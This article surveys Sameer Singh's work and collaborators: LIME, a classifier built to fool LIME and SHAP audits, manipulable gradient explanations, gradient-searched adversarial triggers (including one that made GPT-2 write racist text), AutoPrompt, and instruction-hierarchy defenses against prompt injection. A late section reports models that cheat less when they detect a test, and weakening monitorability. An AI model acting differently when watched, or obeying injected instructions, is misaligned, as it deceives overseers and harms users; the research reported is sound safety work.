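# Sameer Singh's influence through students and collaborators in robustness and interpretability

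## Sameer Singh's group and the people who worked with him

Sameer Singh is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine. He works on the robustness and interpretability of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Robustness is how well a model works when its input changes, by accident or on purpose. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its outputs. Singh's best-known papers, written with students and colleagues, introduced LIME (a method for explaining single predictions), universal adversarial triggers (short phrases that push a model toward a chosen output), AutoPrompt (a program that searches for effective prompts) and CheckList (a procedure for testing language software). He also helped develop an attack that makes LIME give misleading explanations.

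Singh completed his PhD at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in 2014, then was a postdoc at the University of Washington before moving to Irvine, according to UMass NLP's *Alumni*. UC Irvine's *CS Faculty* still listed him in June 2026. His profile, UC Irvine's *Sameer Singh*, lists paper awards at six conferences between 2016 and 2022, including one for LIME and one for CheckList. Singh notes on his homepage, *Sameer Singh*, that the 2019 award went to AllenNLP Interpret, a toolkit for explaining predictions, rather than to the triggers paper, which came out at the same conference.

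Singh also works in industry. In 2021 he joined the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) as a fellow, and Spiffy, the company he later co-founded, grew out of research there, according to GeekWire's *Walmart tech vet, AI2 research scientists are behind new Seattle startup Spiffy*. Spiffy fits language models to the voice and rules of individual retail brands. It incorporated in late 2022 and raised about $6 million in its first year, according to UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement* (2025). The company is now called Envive, and its 2025 biography *Sameer Singh* lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer. Singh told UC Irvine that his academic ideas about evaluating models "carry over into the company", but he named no particular method.

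### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. A common word is often a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five.

The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that may have hundreds or thousands of entries. It does arithmetic on the embeddings of all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

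Developers train a model by reducing a measure of its error, such as a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct next token. The gradient is how fast this error changes as each number in the input or the model changes. If the gradient for a number is 3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.03. Training uses the gradient to repeatedly move each number inside the model a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

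An attacker can instead leave the model unchanged and compute the gradient for the embeddings of the input to find what kind of change to the text would raise the error fastest. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, which many companies keep secret. Text also comes in whole tokens, so shifting the embedding of "good" by 0.01 doesn't produce another word, and the attacker can use the gradient only to choose which replacement words to try.

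An adversarial example is an input changed deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a program might correctly classify a film review as positive, then classify it as negative after someone swaps one harmless word. People can also write adversarial examples by hand, without using gradients. These examples bear on interpretability as well as robustness, because a word that flips the answer is a clue to what the model was relying on. Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, in its owner's interests, to find failures before others do.

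### What the group works on now

Singh's group, UCI NLP (natural language processing), describes its current research as testing models and benchmarks until they fail, explaining what models do and where explanations mislead, and adding logical structure and control to what models write. Its recent testing work includes a study of agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user. Developers often test an agent by having a second LLM play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and they matched speakers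 of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), which appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, best represents the work on control. It starts from a practical problem with base models, which have had only their first training. A base model only continues text, so given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions. Developers therefore train it again to follow instructions, and have to repeat this costly step for each new model. Fei and colleagues call the result an "aligned" model, mostly in this narrow sense and not to mean that it agrees with human values.

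Nudging skips the second training of the large model and borrows a few words from a small aligned one. The large base model writes token by token, and its likeliest next token stands as long as the probability of that token is at least a threshold γ, which Fei and colleagues set at 0.3 or 0.4. At the first position where

max P_base(next token | text so far) < γ,

the small model supplies one word, and the base model carries on from the lengthened text. The small model also writes a short stretch ahead each time it steps in. If that stretch reaches the end of an answer, the program keeps all of it and stops.

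So little help may be enough because, as earlier research had found, instruction training changes a model's choices at only a few positions, mostly in matters of style such as an opening "Sure" or "First". Fei and colleagues looked for positions where the aligned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three. The base model's confidence was below a threshold of 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of all positions, so its uncertainty is a decent guide to where help is needed. It is less clear whether a small aligned model gives the same help as a large one. At these positions on grade-school math problems, the large model's first choice was among the small one's top three 88% of the time for Google's Gemma-2 family and 83% for Meta's Llama-2, but only 38% for AI2's OLMo.

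The average scores over eleven standard tests of math, common sense, symbol puzzles and general knowledge were as follows, in percent.

| Family (large and small model, in billions of parameters) | Large base model | Small aligned model | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70 and 7) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27 and 2) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7 and 1) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

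Comparing the method with the base model alone overstates its benefit, since a base model without examples in its prompt often fails for reasons that have little to do with ability. The small aligned model is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is still 10 to 15 points. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words joined together, the large Gemma-2 base model scored 6.7% and the small aligned model 4.7%. Together they scored 86%, slightly more than the large aligned model. The method's success against large aligned models comes partly from behavior those models acquired in their second training. For example, they tended to answer that the chance was 50% when asked which way up a coin lies after several people have or have not flipped it.

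Nudging added about 15% to the running time of the large Llama-2 model. It also made base models safer on a set of risky prompts, as judged by another LLM, but Fei and colleagues warn that a small model trained to produce harmful text could steer a large one to do the same. They leave open how well the method handles long, complicated instructions, and how well it works with newer models whose later training adds real skill in math or programming as well as better behavior. The second question matters more for current models than for the 2023 and 2024 models they tested.

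### Students and collaborators

The people who wrote the well-known papers with Singh had quite different working relationships with him, and some are easily mistaken for his students.

Four of them belonged to his Irvine group. Dheeru Dua was first author of DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, and published with Singh until 2023, according to UCI NLP's publication list. By March 2025 she was at Google DeepMind, according to her affiliation in *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025). Dylan Slack, who worked on the attack on LIME, was a PhD student from 2019 to 2023, advised by Singh and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard, according to his CV, *dylan z slack CV*. By April 2024 he was a research scientist at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, according to his homepage, *Dylan Slack*.

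Yasaman Razeghi co-wrote AutoPrompt and Nudging, and led a study of how often the numbers in arithmetic questions occur in training data. She was still a PhD student at Irvine in November 2024, when she gave a talk there with the same title as her dissertation from that year, *Evaluating Foundational Models Using Insights from Their Pretraining Data*. Singh and the Irvine professor Padhraic Smyth jointly advised Robert Logan, who also co-wrote AutoPrompt and finished in 2022. A UC Irvine list of Smyth's former students, which includes 2024 graduates, lists him as working at Dataminr.

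Marco Tulio Ribeiro, the first author of LIME (2016) and CheckList (2020), worked with Carlos Guestrin as a student at the University of Washington. His connection with Singh dates from Singh's postdoc there. Guestrin and Singh co-wrote both papers with him, so the collaboration continued after Singh moved to California.

Matt Gardner was a researcher at AI2 and Singh's colleague, not his student. He co-wrote DROP and the triggers paper, both from 2019, and several papers with Singh's students up to 2022.

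Among Singh's collaborators, Eric Wallace has had the later career that matters most for the safety of commercial models, and he too was never Singh's PhD student. He did undergraduate research at the University of Maryland and an internship at AI2, according to The Org's *Eric Wallace*, and he was at AI2 when he and Singh wrote the triggers paper. He then took a PhD at Berkeley with Dan Klein and Dawn Song. He kept working with Singh for a while after that, and both were co-authors with Klein on a 2021 paper about why small changes to a prompt alter a model's accuracy so much. Wallace has been at OpenAI since November 2023. A University of Pennsylvania announcement of a March 2026 talk describes his job there as making the next generation of LLMs safer, more robust and more private.

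Shi Feng was the second author of the triggers paper and worked with Wallace and Singh again on the 2021 paper. He finished a postdoc at New York University in 2024 and became an assistant professor at George Washington University.

### Three grades of evidence for influence

Because these careers are so intertwined, a claim that Singh's work shaped later work needs careful support. The evidence varies in strength, depending on whether the later work credits Singh's, continues it or only resembles it.

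Credit is the strongest evidence of influence. A later paper gives credit when it states that it builds on an earlier one or took a method, dataset or code from it. In Nudging, for example, Fei and colleagues credit a 2023 analysis by Lin and colleagues with the finding that instruction training changes only a few tokens, and then repeat a similar measurement. A bare citation is weaker evidence, because researchers also cite work just to distinguish their own from it. Credit goes to all of a paper's authors, and author order does not reveal whose idea it was. Singh is listed last on the triggers, AutoPrompt and CheckList papers, the place computer scientists usually give to the senior researcher, and second of three on LIME.

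Continuation means that the same person carries on the same line of research somewhere else. Wallace is the obvious case, since he worked on attacks on language models in 2019 and later on defending them at OpenAI. Singh's influence on that work is hard to separate from that of Klein and Song, who supervised Wallace for longer. Dua's case is much weaker. In the 2025 DeepMind paper, Eisenstein and colleagues have several copies of one model answer questions as a team, each with different search tools. They reward the whole team for correct answers, so that the model learns when to search and when to express uncertainty. This subject is only loosely connected to DROP, and Dua is one of eight authors and not among the four listed as core contributors.

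Without a record that one piece of work led to another, a reader can conclude only that the two are similar. Fei and colleagues, for instance, mention that in 2024 Shen and colleagues had also made two models write a text together token by token, with special training for each pair. They present that method as similar to Nudging but do not say that Nudging came from it. People who face the same problem with the same tools often reach similar answers, so a group that publishes later is not necessarily following the earlier one.

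## Explanations of predictions, and models built to fool them

LIME is the earliest of Singh's well-known methods. It produces post hoc explanations, meaning that it is separate from the model and explains the model's predictions after training. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Users need to be able to run the classifier on new inputs, but they don't need access to its internal numbers.

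### How LIME works

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 60% chance of being positive, and a reader wants to know which words produced that figure. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, each with a random selection of words removed, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model adds up one number per word, and LIME presents those numbers as the explanation.

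Suppose only two words affect a classifier's output, "great" and "dull". The classifier gives a probability of 0.6 with both words, 0.9 with only "great", 0.2 with only "dull" and 0.5 with neither. Starting from 0.5, adding 0.4 for "great" and subtracting 0.3 for "dull" reproduces all four figures, so LIME would assign the words weights of +0.4 and −0.3. Few real classifiers follow such a simple rule everywhere, but for LIME the rule only has to hold near the one input being explained.

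In symbols, f is the classifier, x is the input and g is a candidate explanation. LIME looks for the g that minimizes

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros for words present and absent. L is therefore the sum of the squared gaps between the classifier and the explanation, weighted by closeness. The closeness π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, at a rate set by σ. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any explanation longer than K words, which rules those out. For photographs, LIME grays out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

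This method can't explain some behavior. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no single patch is responsible, so a list of important patches can't express the rule. A linear formula also fits badly where the classifier's output curves sharply even close to x.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which keeps LIME's linear formula but replaces its hand-picked closeness weights with weights from game theory. These give each feature (a word, or a column in a table) a contribution equal to the average change it makes to the prediction over every possible order of adding the features. The contributions therefore add up exactly to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction, which LIME does not guarantee. Lundberg and Lee clearly credit LIME, labeling their general-purpose version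 "Linear LIME + Shapley values".

### What people learned from the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked LIME on classifiers simple enough to read directly, each using at most ten words per review. LIME recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used.

They then turned to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of the test posts right. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On religious and atheist web pages from elsewhere, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test. Anyone choosing by test score would therefore have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers without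 machine learning training usually picked the better one after reading a few explanations of each. They did best when an algorithm chose examples that together covered the most important words. In another experiment, such workers marked words for deletion over three rounds, and each retrained classifier went to more workers for the next round. The final classifiers each took just under 11 minutes of marking in total and did much better on the web pages.

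In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They taught it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small, and no comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

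All of these classifiers were either bad by accident or built with no attempt to hide what they relied on. A regulator checking a company's model can't rule out that the company designed it to hide this.

### A classifier that detects the probes

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) considered a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier for decisions such as bail or credit and must let outsiders probe it first. LIME's weak point is its altered copies. For a table of numbers, LIME adds random noise to the entries, so a defendant's record might show 2.4 previous arrests. Real records don't look like that, so a program can learn to distinguish them from the altered copies.

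The attack joins two classifiers. The biased one, f, makes the decisions that the company wants, and a harmless one, ψ, handles the probes:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data,

e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise.

Slack and colleagues built the switch between them by altering every record in their training data the way LIME or SHAP would, then training a standard classifier to separate the altered records from the originals. They needed to know roughly how the auditor's method alters records, but not which people the auditor would ask about.

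Their main example uses COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The biased classifier predicts one outcome for every African-American defendant and the opposite outcome for everyone else. The harmless classifier uses only a decoy, an invented column with no correlation with race. For one defendant, LIME gave these weights:

| Feature | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
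| Race | −0.42 | 0 |
| Decoy | 0 | 0.42 |
| Average of the others | 0 | 0 |

LIME's arithmetic is correct in both columns. After the attack, ψ produces the outputs for LIME's probes, and the decoy does determine those outputs. But a different classifier is used for real defendants.

Slack and colleagues repeated the attack on records of 1,994 US communities, hiding the percentage of residents who were white, and on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, hiding gender. In the German data, the decoy was an existing column, the loan rate as a share of income. They measured how often the attack pushed the hidden feature out of first place in the explanation, and how often the disguised classifier made the same prediction as the biased one on real records not used in training.

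| Data | Hidden feature displaced, LIME | Hidden feature displaced, SHAP | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The disguised classifier departs from the biased one only when the detector mistakes a real record for a probe. At 75% agreement between the two classifiers, the company has therefore given up a good part of the discrimination it wanted to hide. SHAP was also harder to fool when ψ used two decoys together, and race was then no longer the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that contributions must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features.

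The attack's success depends on how accurate its detector is. Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality and rated each by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most altered records and raises few false alarms. With a poor detector, the explanations still ranked race as the most important feature. The attack began to work on SHAP at a score of about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. LIME withstood the attack up to a higher score but then failed abruptly, and was very vulnerable above 0.8. Changing LIME's σ setting didn't help the auditor, since the attack worked equally well over a wide range of values. Switching methods was more useful, because a classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

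The experiment shows that such classifiers are easy to build from standard parts, but not that anyone has deployed one. The biased classifiers are also extreme, since each uses only a single forbidden feature. The disguised classifier treats real people much as the biased one does, so an auditor who has its decisions about real defendants could catch the bias more simply by counting those decisions by race. The attack defeats an audit that relies on explanations based on artificial records. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that explanations can make an unfair model look fair, as Slack and colleagues acknowledge. Slack's group added a practical way to fool two popular tools in their default form.

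### Misleading gradients

Slack and colleagues left open whether gradient-based explanations had a similar weakness. These explanations rate a word by how much the model's error would change if the word's embedding changed slightly. Many researchers considered them more faithful than LIME because they use the model's internal numbers.

Later in 2020, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that a developer can control gradient-based explanations too. Singh and Wallace were co-authors, and the team targeted AllenNLP Interpret, the toolkit that had won Singh and his colleagues an award the year before. Wang and colleagues cite the attack on LIME as a precedent. Singh co-authored both papers, so they were continuing his earlier work as well as crediting it.

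Their method relies on the fact that a function can have a steep slope while its value barely changes, like small ripples on a large hill. They trained a second model, the "facade", to give every answer the same score but to have very large gradients at chosen words. Then they added its output to that of the original model:

merged(x) = original(x) + facade(x).

The facade favors no answer, so the original model still determines the prediction. The two models' gradients also add up, and the facade's gradients dominate the sum. To make the trick less visible, a developer can combine the two models' weights layer by layer. The merged model is the same size as a standard larger model and runs on the same code.

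On film reviews, the merged model gave the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. The share of reviews in which the simplest gradient method ranked the first word as the most important rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. The manipulation was weaker on a reading test, where the same figure rose from 0.5% to 49%. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data skewed to make it rely on gender. The manipulation moved the importance given to "he", "she" and similar words from 15% above that of the average word to 56% below it. The facade had been trained on film reviews, so a developer could reuse a facade for a different task.

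Integrated Gradients mostly resisted the attack. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and small ripples largely cancel out along the way. In the biographies it still gave gender words 54% more importance than average. But when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original model to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word of a film review as most important in 48% of cases, up from 2%. LIME and SHAP are immune to this attack because they don't use gradients. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, though they don't know whether one model could fool all of them.

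### Attempts at more reliable explanations

In *SHLIME* (August 2025), Chauhan, Duguet and four colleagues at the University of Michigan repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results, with LIME failing sharply above a detector score of about 0.75. They mostly ran the original code, so this confirms that the published results are reproducible but is a weaker check on the experiment's design. They then multiplied LIME's value for each feature by SHAP's, hoping to combine LIME's late failure with SHAP's gradual one. The product identified race reliably up to a detector score of about 0.75, after which its performance declined slowly.

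This result is promising against old attacks. Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that they never built one for the combination. A real opponent would build one. Multiplication also has a weakness, because if an attack brings LIME's weight for race to exactly zero, the product is zero however large SHAP's value is.

Slack also worked with Singh on a different fault. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) gave each weight a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The center of the range is the weight that LIME or SHAP would have given. On COMPAS, they computed 95% intervals for LIME from 100 altered copies and compared them with weights computed from 10,000.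 The intervals contained those weights 95.5% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the SHAP version. Explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly, with stability 53% better on average.

The method can also estimate how many more copies a user needs to reach a given precision. The total grows with the inverse square of the interval's width, so an interval half as wide takes about four times as many copies.

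None of this stops the attack on LIME, and Slack and colleagues write that their versions, if they alter records in the same way, are probably still vulnerable. The intervals measure the uncertainty from having too few probes. In the COMPAS example, more probes would only produce more outputs from the harmless classifier, and the interval for race would narrow around zero.

Slack and Singh later worked on a system for people who find explanation tools hard to use. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which answers typed questions about a model, such as how a patient's predicted risk of diabetes would change with lower blood sugar. A language model translates each question into a command in a small query language. Ordinary software then runs the command and puts the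 result into a prewritten sentence, so the language model cannot invent an answer. The best language model tested produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset.

To answer questions about feature importance, TalkToModel runs SHAP and four configurations of LIME, then chooses the explanation that scores best on a faithfulness test. The test adds a little noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes.

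Slack and colleagues compared the system with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine learning professionals ten questions about a diabetes model, five to answer with each tool.

| Group and tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
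| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the professionals, one of whom preferred to look at the data directly. The questions tested whether people could find what the tools report, such as whether glucose matters more than age for a given patient, but not whether those reports are true of the model. The faithfulness test protects only partly against false reports because it also runs the model on altered records, and a classifier that could detect those records might pass. With CheckList, Ribeiro moved from explanations to written tests of behavior.

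### Language models that recognize tests

Developers test large language models for cheating and other harmful behavior before release, and some models now detect these tests. If detecting a test changes a model's behavior, the model resembles the classifier used to attack LIME, which behaves well only when probed.

There is some evidence of such a change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment built to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

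Anthropic's tests of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states judged that recognizing a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

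One possible safeguard is monitoring after release, in which another AI model usually reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. That reasoning is also a kind of explanation, though it comes from the model itself instead of a separate method. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

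On present evidence, the connection with Singh's work is resemblance, the weakest of the three grades. Evaluators would have found that language models can recognize tests even if no one had attacked LIME. Slack and colleagues built their switch deliberately, with a separate detector whose accuracy they could measure. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for consistent behavior whether or not the model is being tested, so evaluators have to look for an unplanned switch from outside, for instance by changing one line of a prompt and counting how often the behavior changes.

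## Attack phrases found by gradient search, and the defenses that followed

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019), Singh and four co-authors searched for universal adversarial triggers, short phrases that push a model toward one chosen output, whatever text comes with them. The search adds words to a text, whereas LIME, published three years earlier, deletes them to find out which ones a prediction depends on. Finding a trigger requires access to a model's parameters, but using one doesn't, so one skilled attacker could publish a phrase for others to use. Triggers also help researchers study a model, because a phrase that works on thousands of sentences must exploit something more general than the oddity of a single sentence that an ordinary adversarial example may rely on.

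### How the search works

The attacker picks a target output, such as "negative" for film reviews, and looks for the trigger t that minimizes the average error over a whole dataset:

average over all x of L(target, f(t; x)).

Here f is the model, and (t; x) is the review x with the trigger t in front. The error, or loss, L is low when the model gives the target a high probability. A phrase that works on only a few reviews leaves the average loss high, so the search favors phrases that work on nearly all of them.

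With a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are 27 trillion possible three-word phrases, far too many to try. The search therefore starts from a dummy phrase such as "the the the" and replaces its words one at a time, using the gradient to predict which replacements will help. Wallace and colleagues credit this estimate to HotFlip, a 2018 method by Ebrahimi and colleagues. It treats the loss as a straight slope around the current word's embedding, which gives each candidate word w the score

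score(w) = (e_w − e_current) · ∇L.

The e's are embeddings, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss averaged over a batch of inputs. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The score is the predicted change in the loss, so lower is better.

Suppose embeddings had only two entries, the current word's embedding were (0, 0), and the gradient were (2, −1). A candidate at (−1, 0) would score 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 0 = −2. Candidates at (0, 1) and (1, 1) would score −1 and 1. The search would try (−1, 0) first, and (1, 1) would be expected to weaken the attack.

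Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change, so the program runs the model on the most promising candidates to measure their true loss. It also uses beam search, which keeps several phrases at each step because the best first word on its own may not belong to the best phrase. At each position it might extend each of five phrases with 20 candidates, then keep the five results with the lowest loss. Beam search made little difference against models that sort texts into categories but helped considerably against models that answer questions about a passage.

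### What the triggers revealed

The most striking results came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word before the second sentence cut accuracy on the entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of them as contradictions.

The word "championship" worked almost as well as "nobody", reducing accuracy to below 1% on all three models tested. Accuracy fell the most on the one model not used in the search. One could object that "nobody" changes the meaning of a sentence, so that "contradiction" is no longer clearly wrong, but this doesn't explain the effect of "championship".

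Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the dataset. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. The models had learned to treat such words as evidence for the label, often without regard to the first sentence. Someone could have found these attacks by counting: "no", chosen for its high PMI alone, cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%. Contrast sets, a later method that Gardner and Singh worked on, expose such shortcuts through small edits to test examples.

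PMI explained much less on SQuAD, where models answer questions by selecting words from a passage. Triggers built from high-PMI words did only slightly better there than inserting the attacker's chosen answer alone. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, leaving only "who?" or "when?", the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. One model was evidently picking whatever looked like a person or a date and making little use of the rest of the question.

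The team also attacked GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. They wrote thirty racist statements as targets for the search. The resulting trigger, six tokens of near-nonsense, led the smallest GPT-2 to produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. It did the same in 58% of samples from a version three times as large. GPT-2 was a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would respond.

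### From attacks to useful prompts

The same search can look for phrases that make a model more accurate. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, used it to study what BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in blanks in text, had learned before anyone trained them for a particular task. The program puts a review, several trigger tokens and a blank into a template. It then adds up the probabilities of words that indicate each label:

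p(positive | prompt) = sum of p(blank = w | prompt) over the words w that indicate "positive".

The search changes the trigger tokens to raise the probability of the correct label. The best template for RoBERTa placed "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With this template, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers had written by hand. On a test of facts such as which instrument a musician plays, BERT's first choice was right 43.3% of the time with prompts found by the search, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts and 31.1% for handwritten ones.

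These comparisons somewhat favor AutoPrompt because, unlike a handwritten prompt, it learns from labeled examples, up to 1,000 for each type of fact. Shin and colleagues kept the training answers out of the prompts, but they acknowledge that on unbalanced data a prompt often only makes the most common answer more likely. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training examples rather than from knowledge the model already had.

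Shin and colleagues describe the AutoPrompt search as a variant of the one in the triggers paper, and Wallace and Singh co-wrote both papers. Zou and colleagues (2023), who attacked chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, call their search a simple extension of AutoPrompt. Attack phrases transfer between models less reliably than the early results suggested, and Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models.

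### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

At OpenAI, Wallace has worked mostly on defense. His first major paper there was about prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model wrongly follows them. For example, an email assistant might open a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that models are vulnerable because they give all text about the same authority. Operating systems solved a similar problem by giving programs different privileges. They propose a hierarchy that puts the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and web pages and other tool outputs last. Under it, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones, such as a request to a car sales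 bot to speak Spanish, and ignore one that conflicts with them.

The researchers used two kinds of training examples to teach this. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to give the answer it would give to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. They also trained another language model to write injections for web pages, rewarding it for confusing the target.

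They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing it with a version that had similar training but without these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. It improved by up to 34% on types of attack that the researchers had left out of training. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests, mainly ones written to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

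Wallace and colleagues discuss an earlier training-based defense against prompt injection, a 2024 method by Sizhe Chen and colleagues that trained models to ignore all instructions in a user's input. Wallace and colleagues' method introduced several levels of authority, with lower-level instructions still valid when they cause no conflict. It is too generous to call their method the first training-based response to prompt injection, as *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does.

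OpenAI has since extended the idea. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four levels, with the developer between the system and the user, and state the rule exactly. Let B be the set of responses still allowed and C the set that the next instruction down would accept. Then

new B = B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and new B = B otherwise.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model should still follow a user's request to answer in French, since it can do so without revealing the PIN, but it should disregard a request for the PIN itself because any response that granted it would break the rule.

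During training, an attacking model generates a message and revises it based on whether it worked, while the defending model learns from the results. Each task has a short program that checks the answer, which leaves less room for dispute about what counts as a failure. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success.

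| Model | Tasks on which attackers succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 32.8 |
| After training | 11.7% | 52.4 |
| After training, with a second check of each answer | 7.1% | 43.1 |

On OpenAI's fixed set of injection attacks against agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%. But when Guo and colleagues kept the defending model fixed and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate rose steadily, although the second check slowed the increase. The retrained model also scored slightly lower on a measure designed to reflect users' style preferences.

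### Prompt injection defenses in late 2026

Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organization, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June, as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

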